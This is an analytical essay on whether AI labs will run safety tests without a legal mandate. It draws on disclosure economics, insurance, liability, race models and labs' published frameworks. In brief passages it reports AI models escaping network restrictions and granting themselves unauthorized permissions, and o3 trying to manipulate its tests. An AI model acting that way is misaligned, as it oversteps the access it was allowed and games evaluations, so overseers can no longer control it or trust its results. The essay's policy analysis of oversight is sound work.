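Even if experts endorse a test, labs need a reason to take it. Ball expects them to take it, and economic theory partly supports him. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, sellers reveal the quality of their products without a legal requirement, because customers assume the worst about a seller who stays silent. Economists call this unraveling. If it happened in AI, a lab that refused a respected test would lose business, and a mandate would add little.

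### A market with five labs

Suppose five labs make models whose safety is worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to buyers. Each lab knows how safe its own model is. Buyers know the five values but not which lab has which, so at first they pay every lab the average, 60.

Now suppose a free and trustworthy test becomes available. The safest lab takes it and gets 100 instead of 60. The other four labs are worth 50 on average, so buyers will pay each of them only 50, and the lab worth 80 now gains by testing too. The labs worth 60 and 40 then test for the same reason. The lab worth 20 gains nothing by testing, but buyers can work out its value because it is the only one left.

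The table shows what each lab gains by testing once every safer lab has done so.

| Safety of the lab's model | Test is free | Test costs 15 | Test costs 15 and buyers value safety half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 25 | 5 |
| 80 | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| 60 | 20 | 5 | -5 |
| 40 | 10 | -5 | -10 |
| 20 | 0 | -15 | -15 |

If the test costs 15, the labs at 40 and 20 don't take it. They are the least safe, so most of the industry could adopt a test while the labs that most need it do not. The cost includes the evaluator's fee and any losses from delaying a release or showing outsiders the lab's secrets.

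The last column covers a case where half the harm falls on people who aren't customers, such as patients at a hospital that a criminal hacks with the model's help. Buyers then value safety half as much. Only the safest lab gains by testing. The lab at 80 breaks even, and the others would lose money.

The cost of testing is, by itself, a weak argument for requiring it. Dranove and Jin's (2010) research review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, explains that if sellers stay quiet only because disclosure is expensive, forcing them by law to disclose wastes money. In the example, making the last two labs test would cost 30 and only shift 10 from the worse lab to the better one.

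Harm to strangers is a much stronger argument. Suppose a lab could spend $12 million on a safety improvement that prevents $20 million of harm. If buyers bore all the harm, they would pay $20 million more for the safer model, and the lab would make the improvement. If strangers bear half of it, buyers will pay only $10 million more, and the lab would lose $2 million even though the improvement is worth more than it costs. Economists call such harm to people outside the sale an externality, and it is a standard reason for markets to fail.

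Even buyers who know exactly how dangerous a model is to other people may not pay to make it safer. In *Do Food Labels Make a Difference*, the US Department of Agriculture economists Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff found something similar with food: compulsory labels usually do better at informing shoppers than at reducing harm to the environment or to other people's health. A law that only requires labs to publish their test results would probably have the same weakness.

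### Conditions that labs and buyers may not meet

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind unraveling, and several of them hold less well for AI. For example, buyers have to notice when a lab has not tested and draw the right conclusion. If buyers in the example kept paying 60 to any untested lab, only the labs at 100 and 80 would gain from testing, even if the test were free.

A lab also has to know how safe its own model is, and a lab that hasn't tested for a danger may not know whether its model poses it. Buyers can't distinguish that lab from one that tested privately and hid a bad result, so they can't treat silence as proof of a bad model.

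The theory also assumes that quality varies along a single scale. A model might be hard to jailbreak but easy to steal, and the lab could publish only the jailbreak result. Dranove and Jin describe research on nursing homes that had to report some measures of quality but not others. The homes didn't improve significantly on the reported measures, and they got worse on the unreported ones.

Sometimes every company in an industry has a reason to keep quiet about the dangers of its products. Cigarette makers were all reluctant to reveal the long-term harm of smoking, even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others, because doing so would have put people off cigarettes. A lab with a relatively safe model could have the same reason to withhold its test results if they would frighten customers away from AI. So far, though, labs have talked about the dangers of AI far more openly than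 tobacco companies talked about cancer.

Buyers must also be able to trust the test. One study that Dranove and Jin cite found that websites with a seal from the online certifier TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, apparently because TRUSTe did little checking.

Even honest evaluators can produce a misleading result if the lab decides what to publish. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 20% of the time. If a lab hires three independent evaluators and publishes only the best result, the chance that a dangerous model appears safe rises to about 49%. Buyers could trust a good result only if the lab announced each test before starting it.

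### Salad dressing and restaurant grades

American food makers could choose whether to print nutrition labels until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act required most of them to. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Mathios (2000) used labels and supermarket scanner data to compare salad dressings before and after the change. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the fattier ones didn't, roughly as the theory predicts.

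But the fat content of the unlabelled dressings still varied widely, and shoppers had apparently not worked out which were the fattiest. When the law required a label on every dressing, sales of the fattiest ones fell significantly. Unraveling had therefore stopped partway, even though nutrition labels are cheap and believable and the person who eats the dressing bears the harm. AI testing costs more, its results are harder to believe, and less of the harm falls on the customer.

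A study of restaurants in Los Angeles County is more encouraging for people who want to wait. In November 1997 a television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and a month later the county voted to make restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows. For *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie studied inspections from 1996 to 1998, the tax records of 13,544 restaurants, and hospital admissions across California.

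Before restaurants had letter grades for hygiene, their revenue did not respond to their hygiene scores. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. The grades raised inspection scores by about 5%, and Jin and Leslie estimated that the grades cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

Some cities in the county took months to adopt the rule. Until they did, restaurants there received a grade but could choose whether to display it, and the effect on hygiene was nearly the same as under compulsory display. That looks like good evidence for voluntary disclosure, although Jin and Leslie warned that owners may have expected display to become compulsory soon.

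However, the inspections were mandatory, even though restaurants could hide their grades. The study therefore offers some support for a law that requires testing and leaves publication to the market, but very little for leaving testing to the market.

The health finding is also in doubt. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) points out that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen as the outbreak ended even without the grades. The same analysis found the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

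In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result but conceded that the decline was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in nearby counties. That is possible, but the outbreak is a simpler explanation.

The grades may still have prevented some illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2017) found in an earlier version of their work, *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, that a few outbreaks caused most of the hospital admissions, so better methods could miss even a large effect. AI catastrophes would be rarer still, so nobody will be able to show from accident statistics that a test prevents them, at least until it is too late to be useful.

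Customers' responses are easier to measure. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on the review site cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning cut them by a further 9%. So customers do react to bad news about safety if they see it while choosing, but a lab that controls its own publicity has no reason to show it to them then.

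People who have already chosen a product respond much less to ratings. Dranove and Jin report an estimate that published ratings led only 0.7% of retired federal workers to change their health plans. A company that has built its software around one lab's model may be similarly slow to switch.

### Business and government buyers

Business customers know more than diners do and can write tests into their contracts, but they will mainly ask for tests of harms they would suffer themselves. A bank has good reason to pay for a model that someone has tested for making unauthorized payments or leaking customers' data, but much less reason to pay extra for one that won't help a stranger make a virus.

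The historical evidence is mixed on whether customers reward safety, even when it protects them. Arbel recounts that Ford offered seat belts for $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive advantage. Three years later, Volvo introduced the three-point belt, let other companies copy it, and went on to build one of the best-known car brands around safety.

In mid-2025, there were few signs that buyers were punishing labs that disclosed little. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) found that the industry had not settled on norms for transparency and described "systemic opacity in key areas". Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report*, said on a panel that twelve companies had published safety frameworks by February 2026 (Digital Watch, *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, 2026). But the frameworks covered different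 risks, so customers would still have found it hard to compare labs.

Governments have more reason than private buyers to care about harm to strangers, since they answer to the public. Brundage and colleagues want public buyers to require audits, with especially strict conditions for AI in health and defence. Hiroki Hibuka, a law professor on the same panel as Clare, doubted that executives would pay for audits without a clear economic benefit, and thought government contracts could provide one.

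This is plausible, but a proposal and a prediction don't show that contracts have changed what labs test. A lab could also decide that a contract wasn't worth the trouble. The incentive would be much stronger if many agencies and large companies demanded the same test, because the lab could then satisfy all of them by taking it once.

### Investors

Labs need enormous amounts of money, so investors could insist on testing. Dranove and Jin cite evidence that companies in industries that rely more on outside finance disclose more about their finances, and can borrow and raise money more cheaply as a result. Investors might also reward disclosure about safety. But financial disclosure helps them predict their returns, and a test for harm to other people does that only if the harm would eventually cost the company money.

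The clearest recent evidence is Anthropic's stock market flotation in autumn 2026. The company warned investors that its models had got around network restrictions and given themselves permissions nobody had granted. It also disclosed an FTC demand for information and that it had promised to cover other parties' losses without limit, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Investors still reportedly ordered about six times as many shares as the company was selling, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

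The warnings clearly didn't deter investors, who may still have taken safety into account. They may have thought Anthropic was safer than its rivals, or that the likely profits outweighed the risks. Anthropic's disclosures also weren't purely voluntary, because securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the main risks.

### Insurers

Insurers could reward testing by charging tested labs less, and some already have a way to do so. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, these insurers often decide whether to cover AI risks by running simulations to estimate how likely a system is to make errors, which amounts to an audit.

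Labs can buy very little of this cover. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Insurers that specialise in AI think the biggest labs' potential liabilities run to tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers have an interest in large estimates, but even a tenth of those sums would far exceed Munich Re's limit. In 2025 OpenAI had reportedly secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though a source cited by Insurance Journal (2025) said the figure was much lower.

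Anthropic acknowledges in its IPO filing that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Part of the problem is that insurers, according to EconoFact, have no reliable data on AI incidents from which to predict future losses. A legal duty to report incidents would help provide that data, so regulation might be needed before the insurance market could work.

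When labs can't buy enough insurance, they may set aside their own money instead. Anthropic reportedly did so for part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A lab that insures itself loses the outside check an insurer would have provided.

Many insurers are also trying to avoid AI risk altogether. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording, has written three clauses that exclude various harms from generative AI. The insurer Berkley has a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. A review of state filings found 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general business liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law.

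Those filings show that insurers want the option to use the exclusions, but not how often they use them. In July, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would do so. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a market split over AI cover, with no clear standard.

A blanket exclusion gives labs no reason to test, because the insurer refuses to cover tested and untested models alike. An exclusion would encourage testing only if the insurer waived it for customers who used a model that had passed an agreed test. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who chaired the panel that Digital Watch recorded, cited aerospace as a precedent. He said companies there need a quality certificate called AS9100 to get insurance.

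Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policies to build a similar market for AI. Shana Mansbach of Fathom also expects insurance to encourage companies to seek verification. Her forecast deserves some caution because Fathom is the nonprofit behind the model law on private verifiers and is promoting that system.

The market for AI insurance may still develop. Insurers once covered cyberattacks by accident, under policies that didn't mention them, then excluded them, and later sold separate cyber insurance. AI cover may be following the same path. Cowbell plans to start selling a policy to small and medium-sized businesses in January 2027 that covers losses when an AI agent exceeds its authority or acts without approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create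 New Risks*. The policy would be useful for companies that use AI, but it wouldn't cover a lab against a catastrophe.

### Courts

Negligence law can put some pressure on labs to run a test that experts agree on, even without a new statute. Someone harmed by a model can sue the lab and argue that it failed to take reasonable care. If specialists recommend a test and most labs run it, a lab that skipped it will struggle to defend that decision. Arbel expects best practices to become a standard of reasonable care in this way.

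A court can hold a company liable for skipping a precaution even if most of its industry skips it too. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, which would have picked up the weather warnings. Most tugboat companies didn't supply such radios at the time. Once experts had agreed on an AI test, a court might likewise expect a lab to run it even if its rivals did not. This is probably the best legal argument for Ball's approach, because expert agreement could create something close to a duty without a vote in Congress.

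But the victim would also have to show that skipping the test caused the harm, which is harder when the test is weak. If the test catches 80% of dangerous models, a court could conclude that it would probably have caught this one. If it catches only 40%, the lab can reply that the model would probably have passed. The victim would also need to show that the lab would have acted on a bad result.

Liability can discourage testing. A lab that gets a bad result and releases the model anyway has created evidence against itself. This is less of a problem when experts agree on a test, because skipping it would look careless. But a lab might still prefer not to look for dangers that have no agreed test.

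Dranove and Jin describe a similar problem with compulsory disclosure, where a drug company might run fewer studies if it had to publish everything it learned about side effects. A law that requires companies to publish test results is therefore safer if it also requires the tests.

Most AI lawsuits so far have concerned matters other than safety testing. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal, found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Patent and copyright claims made up about 23% of the cases, and claims over privacy and similar personal harms about 10%. People have also sued over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide, which gives labs a reason to test for that danger. Courts might treat failure to test a model for biological weapons risks as negligence, but these cases are not evidence that they would.

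### Harms larger than a lab can pay for

A lawsuit can't take more than a company has. Suppose a lab has assets of $100 billion, and its model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and halves that chance would prevent an average of $5 billion of damage a year, so it is well worth buying. But the lab can lose only its $100 billion, so the safeguard saves it an average of just $500 million a year, half of what it costs.

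Insurance doesn't close the gap, because an insurer pays no more than the policy limit. With a $50 million policy, the same safeguard would reduce the insurer's expected payout by only $250,000 a year, so the lab couldn't expect a premium discount much larger than that.

The lab's managers might pay for the safeguard anyway, because they don't want to hurt people or destroy their company. Courts could also add punitive damages after a smaller accident that nearly became a catastrophe, since a lab could still afford to pay them. But this works only if a smaller accident happens first, and the Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times a victim's compensation.

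## Whether competition between labs defeats voluntary testing

A lab that skips a test may lose customers or lose lawsuits, but it may gain more by getting ahead of a rival that stops to test. Whether voluntary testing survives competition depends on whether the losses from skipping tests are larger than the gains.

### Two labs and one prize

Suppose two labs compete for a market worth 100. They expect to split it evenly if both test their models or neither does. If only one tests, it expects 20 and the other expects 80. Testing costs 5, and a lab that skips it expects to lose p through scandal or liability. The table shows a lab's expected payoff in each case.

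| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Lab tests | 45 | 15 |
| Lab skips | 80 − p | 50 − p |

If p is below 35, each lab does better by skipping testing, whatever its rival does. But if p is above 5, both labs prefer everyone testing to nobody testing. So when p is between 5 and 35, each lab wants a common rule but will not test alone.

At p = 15, for example, both labs skip testing and get 35 each, although they would get 45 each if both tested. A penalty of more than 20 for skipping would make both labs test, so neither would pay it.

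When p is below 5, the labs want no rule, and only preventing harm to the public can justify one. At p = 2, universal testing leaves the two labs worse off by a total of 6, so a rule is worthwhile if it prevents more than 6 in harm to other people.

In these terms, Ball predicts that expert consensus would lift p above 35. Consensus would certainly raise p, since it would make skipping the test look reckless. But if p starts at 15, consensus would have to more than double it. If consensus raised p only to 30, a legal penalty of just over 5 would bring the total above 35, so expert agreement also makes a mandate easier to enforce.

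Only 5 of the 35 is the cost of the test. The other 30 is what a lab loses by falling behind, so quicker tests would help more than cheaper ones. If testing took so little time that a lab could expect only 60 from being the only one to skip it, labs would test voluntarily once p passed 15. This makes Ball's prediction more plausible for a test that takes two or three weeks, but fixing a model that fails could take months.

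Labs also compete again with each new generation of models, so a lab can retaliate if its rival skips testing. At p = 15, a lab that skips testing once gains 20. If its rival then stops testing for good, the lab loses 10 in every later round. Testing is therefore worth continuing if the chance of another round is always at least two in three. This holds only if each lab can see whether the other tested and neither believes that the next model will decide the race.

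Some labs seem to be in the middle range. Anthropic, which had dropped an earlier pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, wrote in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The statement is weak evidence, since a lab risks little by making a promise whose conditions are so hard to meet, but we would expect it from a lab that wants a common rule.

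### When a race needs a rule

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built a more detailed model, in which 100 simulated developers race in pairs and tend to copy whoever does best. The main ingredients are:

- W, the number of rounds of work needed to win, and B, the prize for winning;
- b, the smaller benefit that the pair shares in each round, and c, what it costs to follow safety procedures for a round;
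- s, the speed of a developer that skips safety, where a safe developer has a speed of 1;
- the setback risk, which is the chance that a developer who always skips safety loses everything;
- the chance that others catch a developer skipping safety, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

Each developer is always safe, never safe, or starts safe and then copies its rival's last move.

In a short race the final prize matters far more than the benefits along the way, and the outcome depends on speed and setback risk. If skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, there are three possibilities:

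| Setback risk | What developers do | Effect of a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Mostly act safely | Needless |
| 33% to 78% | Skip safety, though all would do better if all were safe | Helps |
| Below 33% | Skip safety, and do better by it | Does harm |

The lower boundary is 1 − 1/s. Two developers who skip safety finish 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), which makes up for the setbacks unless they lose more than a third of their prizes. The upper boundary is 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 comes from comparing what each kind of developer wins in total against one safe rival and one unsafe rival. A safe developer wins half a prize against the safe rival and nothing against the unsafe one. An unsafe developer wins a whole prize against the safe rival and half a prize against the unsafe one, which is three times as much.

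If skipping safety makes a developer only 10% faster, a rule still helps when the risk of a setback is between about 9% and 70%, because in the model the faster developer takes the entire prize, however small its lead. Several labs sell similar AI systems today, so the model probably exaggerates how much a short delay hurts a developer. Its winner-takes-all assumption would be more realistic if the labs believed that whoever first automated AI research would stay ahead for good.

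With more than two developers, a rule helps over a wider range, since it is more likely that at least one will skip safety and win. In long races, developers mostly act safely without a rule. Han and colleagues find cases where developers are too careful and would do better if someone encouraged them to take risks.

That advice, and the claim that rules do harm at low risk, come from a model whose main version includes only the developers' own losses. If each setback also caused the public losses nine times as large as the developer's, safe development would be better overall once the risk of a setback exceeded about 3%, rather than 33%. A strict rule could still do more harm than good where the danger is minor, but the model gives little reason to avoid testing for catastrophes.

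The model also takes the setback risk as given, whereas real labs have to test their models to estimate it.

### Pledges with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) extends the model by letting two developers promise each other before a race that they will act safely. If both make the promise and one breaks it, the other developer or an outside institution can punish the one that broke it by slowing it down. In one version, the punishment cuts its speed from 1.5 to 0.5, which is slower than a safe rival. A developer that refuses to make the promise can skip safety without punishment.

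Voluntary safety pledges did as well as or better than punishing every developer that skipped safety. When the risk was low, developers declined to sign and did useful work that a general penalty would have discouraged. When the risk was moderate and a rule would help, the pledges reduced unsafe development, especially if developers lost a lot by punishing a rival.

This model is the best theoretical support for a voluntary approach, but only the signing is voluntary. Its penalty is binding, while nothing in the White House accord is. An enforceable contract or a law that punished broken safety promises would be much closer to the model.

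In the main version, developers sign because signers skip safety themselves whenever their rival refuses, so a developer gains nothing by refusing. If real labs did the same, one lab's refusal would lead the careful labs to stop testing too. The simulated developers also learn by copying success over many races, and real labs may not get that chance.

### Newer models and an experiment

Safety testing might not slow the race even if every lab agreed to it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. In the main scenario, racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A shared limit on capability research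 would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. If only one lab kept to the limit, its rivals would slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57%.

Gan applies this to the White House accord. Suppose the accord's audits led every lab to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. The labs would also put more into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. A law requiring the same audits would have the same limitation, because each lab would still choose its own speed. This is a fair criticism of both mandatory and voluntary testing, unless a bad result can stop the work.

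The sizes of these effects are not very reliable. The 75% starting risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the strength of competition so that the simulated labs race at the assumed speed. With a starting risk of 25%, the common limit reduces it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The finding that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule is more believable because it doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

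*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) offers more hope that a lab in the lead will show restraint. It describes two firms that can change speed at any time. The firm that is behind always races. The leader races until its technology is a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. A leader might therefore hold back without a law, just to avoid causing a disaster. But Gan notes that in a model of this kind low risk keeps the race going, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Published test results could help by showing each lab how advanced its rivals are.

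There is little evidence about how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 online participants as rival technology companies. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Whoever got furthest won a prize. But players who won or tied could lose everything, and the chance of this rose the more often they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

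The experiment did not confirm its main predictions. Players chose no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns and found that people tended to copy an unsafe rival. When the two players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds that the participant's next choice would be unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's last choice had been unsafe.

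The effect in the title is weaker. Players who were behind took more risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition itself made people less safe. Lab executives also have shareholders, lawyers and far more time to think than the players did. Still, the copying is a reason to worry about a lab that openly refuses a test, because others may follow it.

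### Agreements between competitors

Labs could try to solve the problem by agreeing among themselves to test. American antitrust law allows much of this. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement in which federal officials said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break the law. Labs could probably share jailbreaks and testing methods on similar terms.

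An agreement about what to do after a bad result is riskier. Felstead explains that courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever the reasons for it. A joint promise to hold back models that fail a test might count as such a deal. Even if a court considered the reasons, safety might not be an acceptable one. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

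Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it. Other labs then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The scheme carries little legal risk if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, more if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and most if the labs sign a formal agreement. The commitments, checks and penalties that would make the scheme work are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement. The pledges backed by sanctions in the 2021 model could have the same problem.

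Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by October 2026 AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could slow down together. Officials have reason to be suspicious, because a joint delay could also protect the labs from competition. Most of the antitrust specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. Guidance would help, but it would not bind state attorneys general or stop private lawsuits.

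It is unclear how much testing antitrust law has prevented. The International Center for Law & Economics suggests that antitrust concerns may limit joint work on unreleased models, citing a 2025 joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only released ones. But this is weak evidence of antitrust law's effect, because labs also want to keep unreleased models secret from their rivals.

As Felstead says, a statute would largely solve the problem, because labs would not be conspiring by obeying it. Each lab can decide to test without the government, but labs may need its help to hold each other to the results.

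### Labs in other countries

A common objection to a national mandate is that it would slow domestic labs and let foreign labs take the lead. Just Security describes Chinese labs as only months behind American companies. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up.

Competition is a strong objection to a long pause by one country, but a weaker one to a short test. Suppose American labs lead by six months, and a law adds a one-month review before each release. If the labs keep developing their next models during the review, their lead in released models falls to five months and doesn't shrink further with later releases. A lab would lose more time if the review blocked a release, but that would happen because the reviewers had found something dangerous.

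Foreign competition is also a problem for voluntary testing. Suppose the rival in the two-lab game is a foreign lab that always skips testing. At p = 15, an American lab gets 15 if it tests and 35 if it doesn't, so testing lowers its payoff by 20 whether or not the law requires it. The objection is therefore an argument for less testing of any kind, unless its supporters want labs to be free to drop a test when a foreign rival gets close. That freedom might preserve a lead, but labs would drop the test when they were most tempted to release a dangerous model.

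A mandate could cover every model sold in the country, wherever its developer is based. A foreign lab would then have to test its models or give up those customers. The mandate wouldn't work well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their developers don't have to sell them. It also wouldn't stop a foreign government from using a dangerous model.

Other countries have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could even drive them towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Agreeing to run the same tests would be a smaller commitment, though each country would still need a way to check that the others complied. A government could also hardly promise that its labs would test their models if it had no power to require it.

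## What labs have done without a legal duty

Before OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it let outside researchers test early versions, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. No AI law required this, and the White House had not yet asked labs to make public promises. Whether voluntary testing is enough depends on how many labs do it, how freely outsiders can examine the models, whether labs keep doing it when it conflicts with their other interests, and whether bad results change what they do.

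### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that both their own staff and outsiders would test new models before release. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined the following year, bringing the total to 16. The text didn't specify a test, a passing score or a deadline, so it was hard to tell whether a company had broken its promise.

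The promise companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 was easier to check. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework would set the level at which the company considered risks intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The promise was weaker on outside tests, whose results companies only had to consider "as appropriate". Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later.

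Twelve of those 20 companies have kept the promise to publish, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). That 60% rate is unimpressive, since a company could keep the promise by putting a document on its website. The paper lists six that have not: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI in China, Mistral AI in France, Inflection AI in the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. IBM and Samsung also signed but are on neither list. xAI had only a draft when the deadline passed and published its final framework six months late. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published anything.

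Several of the missing companies release open-weight models. Outsiders can test these without permission, but only after release, when nobody can recall the weights. Releasing open-weight models doesn't excuse a company from publishing a framework, because Meta published one while releasing them.

Whether a lab has published a framework doesn't show whether it tests. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index graded seven companies in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with substantial testing for large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. The other four were Meta, xAI, Zhipu and DeepSeek.

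More labs have since let governments test their models. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates the American center's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to August 2024. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had done more than 40 evaluations. The British institute, AISI, said it had tested more than 30 models by December 2025. The two totals probably overlap, since both institutes want to test the same leading models. Neither total shows how often a test delayed a release.

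### What labs put in writing

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the lab states the most risk it will accept for each danger. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% if it covers it reasonably well but with important gaps, and 100% if it leaves no room for improvement. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which means who decides and who checks the decision.

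| Lab | Overall | Risk analysis | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |
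| Median | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Best existing practice on every criterion | 54% | 39% | 75% |

The scores are very low, partly because the standard comes from industries that have had decades to learn. They also measure only what labs promise in one document, and a lab may do more or less than it promises. Anthropic's score is for a May 2025 version of its policy, which it has since replaced. SaferAI helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third, write its framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they were generous.

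The last row gives the score for a hypothetical lab that copied the best thing any of the 12 had already written on each criterion. It would get 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the methods are old and well understood. Seven of the 12 labs score zero on internal audit and eight on having a senior executive in charge of risk, though banks have long had both. In risk analysis, even the best combination reaches only 39%, but the labs have a better excuse there because good methods may not exist yet.

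This is about as close as the record comes to a test of Ball's prediction. Many of the criteria cover practices that experts broadly supported in a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues. If expert agreement were enough to make labs act, the median score for governance should be well above 20% by now. A defender of Ball could fairly answer that he meant a specific test with a threshold, not an audit department, though an audit department is also cheaper than holding back a model.

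### How far outsiders can look

OpenAI has used many outside testers. It said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that the testers for its o3 model included the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and that they received early versions as well as launch candidates. For GPT-5, the outside tests covered hacking, planning laboratory work, deceiving overseers and working alone for long periods.

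A lab can list many testers even if each could do only limited testing. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported METR's concern that it had less time with o3 and o4-mini than with an earlier model. METR expected that the models would have scored higher with more testing effort. It had also seen o3 try to manipulate tests in its favour, which is a reason to want more time.

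Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, a practice Apollo Research complained about in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). By then, a lab may have been using the model internally for months. An evaluator who finds a problem that late is also asking the lab to delay the launch, whereas the lab might have quietly fixed the same problem if the evaluator had found it during training.

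METR got much more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The participating labs all gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR planned to repeat the exercise periodically rather than wait for launches, which deals with Apollo's complaint about timing. But METR could disclose a lab's confidential information only with that lab's approval.

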